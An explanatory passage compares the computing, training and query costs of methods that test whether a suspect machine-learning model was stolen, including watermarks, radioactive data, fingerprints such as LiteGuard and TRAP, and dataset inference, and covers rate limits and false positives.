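A watermark adds little work to a training run that the owner is doing anyway. Adi and colleagues included two trigger images in each batch, so the network processed about 2% more images. They also tried four and eight, but two worked best. Adding a watermark to a finished model takes a separate round of training, which Shao and colleagues consider a substantial burden for language models.

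To make radioactive data, Sablayrolles and colleagues adjust the pixels of each marked picture in small steps, and each step runs the picture forward and backward through the marking network. Marking 1% of ImageNet means doing this for about 12,800 pictures. If each took 100 steps, the work would equal about one training pass through ImageNet, and marking 10% would equal about ten. Training their classifier took 90 passes on eight graphics processors.

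A photographer or data seller pays only to mark the data, because the suspect pays to train the suspect model. A company that wants the trace in its own finished model has to retrain that model on the marked data.

The owner can save money by using a marking network that somebody else has trained. Sablayrolles and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to mark photographs of places, and marking 10% of them gave a p-value of 0.0005. Marking the same share of ImageNet gave a p-value below 10^−150. The borrowed network may not be the main reason for the weaker result on places, because the two collections also differ in other ways, including the number of classes.

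Conferrable fingerprints need far more training. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 extracted copies and 18 independent models for CIFAR-10, then 14 copies and 15 independent models for 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures. They call this a one-time effort, but acknowledge that it may be impractical where training even one model is very expensive.

An owner can reuse the independent models for a new version, but has to make new extracted copies because each copy imitates a particular version. Five versions would take 18 independent models and 90 copies, or 108 models in all. The owner may already have some of the independent models, because developers often train several designs before choosing one.

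### Fewer models with LiteGuard

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGuard*, try to reduce this training. They start from MetaV, an older fingerprint that works on many kinds of model, including ones that predict a number instead of a class. MetaV learns a set of test inputs together with a neural network that uses the suspect model's answers to classify it as stolen or independent. Both are trained on a group of stolen models and a group of independent ones. If these groups are small, MetaV tends to overfit to them and do badly on new models.

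LiteGuard's first change is to give each test input its own very simple scoring rule and train each pair separately, so there is less to learn at once. Its second is to add checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. For their CIFAR-100 classifiers, Yang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 passes during the last 200 of 600 passes through the data. Saving checkpoints takes almost no extra resources if the owner planned for it, but an owner who kept only the finished model would have to repeat the training.

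In predicting molecular properties, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.858 with two trained models per group, while MetaV needed ten per group to reach 0.849. On a protein task, LiteGuard did better with one model per group than MetaV did with ten. Yang and colleagues describe these as fivefold and tenfold savings.

The number of models an owner must train is only a rough guide to computing time, because some models take longer to train than others. With one model in each of the two groups, the owner has to train only one new model, because the protected model is the other. With ten in each group, the owner needs 19 new models, but nine of those can be modified copies of the protected model, which usually take much less training than a model built from scratch.

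LiteGuard saves money but is unreliable against distillation. With one model per group, its AUC for distilled copies was 0.786 on CIFAR-100 and 0.534 on the protein task, the latter barely better than guessing. The test may therefore not work for an owner worried mainly about extraction.

### When the judge pays instead

Dataset inference takes less work for the owner than most other methods. But Szyller and colleagues found that it can produce false positives, so a careful judge has to train independent models on data from the same source and check whether the test wrongly flags them as stolen.

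Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many models. If a test flags none of 100 independent models, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the judge needs to test about 300 independent models and find no false positives. Yang and colleagues evaluated LiteGuard on 100 independent and 91 stolen models for each task, far more than they needed to create the fingerprint.

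Training 300 models is practical for small classifiers. It would take about four days on one graphics processor at the speed of Liu and colleagues' false-claim experiment, which took about three hours for ten models. The judge can reuse the models in other disputes about the same task, but a dispute over medical scans would need new models and suitable scans to train them on.

A watermark with random labels needs only a few independent models to catch a dishonest owner, because the binomial formula already gives the probability of chance matches. The white-box test for radioactive data has a similar advantage. Sablayrolles and colleagues checked it on two public pretrained models, so they did not have to train any, and got unremarkable p-values of 0.15 and 0.51.

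### Computing time for language models

Shao and colleagues timed eight language-model fingerprints on four models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using two RTX 4090 graphics processors. PDF, which compares attention weights, and REEF, which compares activations, each finished in under 50 seconds. TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds, or about six GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).

PDF found far more of the derived models in LeaFBench than the slower test did. But PDF needs the suspect model's weights, so an owner can't use it on a model available only through a closed service.

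Most of TRAP's time goes into searching for its test strings. The owner runs this search once for each version of the model and can then send the same strings to many suspects. Testing 50 suspects should therefore take much less than 50 times as long as testing one.

The main expense of a text watermark is testing beforehand whether it will leave a trace in a model trained on the watermarked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes six training runs with different shares of watermarked text. Each run took 3,000 steps with eight passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, or at most about 49 million tokens. In a real dispute, the suspect has already done the training, but an owner who wants to test the watermark first has to pay for a training run and can't afford one on the scale of a frontier model.

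Some preparation work also grows with the number of suspect models. To run the black-box test in *Watermark Basins* on 50 suspects with a total false-positive risk of 1%, an owner needs at least 4,999 decoy keys, each with its own set of answers.

These runtimes can't be compared directly with the costs for image classifiers. Lukas and colleagues used four Tesla P100 processors, which are much older than the RTX 4090, and their classifiers were far smaller than Qwen2.5-7B. The units also differ. Lukas and colleagues count models, as do Yang and colleagues, while Shao and colleagues report seconds and studies of dataset inference count queries. Studies hardly ever report staff time, although somebody has to store the keys and checkpoints, date the commitments and keep private data separate from anything published.

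### Testing 50 suspects

Checking a 100-trigger watermark takes 100 queries per suspect model. Dataset inference takes many more because Blind Walk measures 30 distances for every record. Maini and colleagues report using up to 30,000 queries for 100 records, which is 300 per record, or an average of ten steps per distance. At that rate, a test with ten private and ten public records takes about 6,000 queries per suspect.

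The table compares black-box tests at the sizes used in their papers.

| Test | Queries per suspect | Queries for 50 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash | 10 | 500 |
| Data taggants | 10 | 500 |
| TOPF | about 20 | about 1,000 |
| 100-trigger watermark | 100 | 5,000 |
| Conferrable fingerprint or LiteGuard | 100 | 5,000 |
| Text watermark confined to French | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Dataset inference, 20 records | about 6,000 | about 300,000 |
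| Radioactive text | about 10,000 | about 500,000 |

The numbers don't measure how efficient each test is, because the tests differ in reliability and a query can involve anything from one small picture to a long written answer.

The number of queries needed for dataset inference can vary a lot. Maini and colleagues found that ten directions were usually enough, which would reduce the test to about 2,000 queries. But Blind Walk takes up to 50 steps in each direction if the label doesn't change, so a record can need 1,500 queries. A suspect model that resists small changes will tend to bring the test closer to that limit, and 20 records could then take 30,000 queries.

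Using more records to reduce false positives also takes many queries. Testing 10,000 private records and 10,000 public ones would take about six million queries per suspect model. In Szyller and colleagues' linear model, 10,000 private records still left a 31% false-positive rate.

An owner can sometimes use fewer queries by doing more training. For example, training 100 extra models reduces VeriDIP's CIFAR-10 test to ten queries, one for each of five private and five public records.

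The price of queries is unlikely to determine the choice of method. If a service charged $1 per 1,000 pictures, testing 50 suspect models would cost $5 with the watermark and $300 with dataset inference, both very small amounts compared with legal fees.

Rate limits matter more. If each service allowed 1,000 queries a day, the owner could finish the watermark test at once, but dataset inference would take six days, or 30 days against a suspect model that needed 30,000 queries. Testing 50 suspect models would take no longer than testing one, because the owner could query them all in parallel. But each service would have days to notice the test and change or withdraw its model.

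Blind Walk's many copies of the same picture are also easy to notice. The number of queries alone could look suspicious. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts in the February 2026 distillation accusations averaged about 670 exchanges each, and one dataset inference test sends about nine times as many queries. The owner could spread the queries over several accounts, but that might breach the suspect's terms of service and give the suspect an argument in court.

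A hundred queries are easier to hide among ordinary traffic if they look like ordinary queries. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector to recognise altered pictures, and it distinguished their least altered fingerprints from ordinary pictures with an AUC of only 0.67. A suspect who used it to block the test would also reject many customers' queries. The abstract pictures in Adi and colleagues' watermark look nothing like a customer's photographs and should be much easier to block.

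Reusing the same triggers for all 50 suspects is also risky. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who learns the triggers can retrain the model on them, and they suggest preparing several sets and revealing a new one each time. Fifty sets of 100 would require 5,000 triggers, which could reduce the model's accuracy. Smaller sets may be enough for exact copies. With ten classes and ten triggers per suspect, or 500 triggers in total, requiring six matches keeps the total false-positive risk across all 50 suspects below 1%. However, a thief who damaged the watermark would evade detection more easily with these smaller sets.

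None of this matters if the suspects' weights are public. Testing the models then takes only computing time, and even 300,000 queries to a small image classifier take little of it.

Positive results create more work. At a false-positive rate of 1% per test, an owner who tests 50 independent models has about a 40% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as an initial screening result and following it with tests on new inputs, a search for other evidence and, if necessary, a formal decision by a third party. For an owner with many suspect models, the staff and lawyers for this follow-up may well cost more than all the queries.
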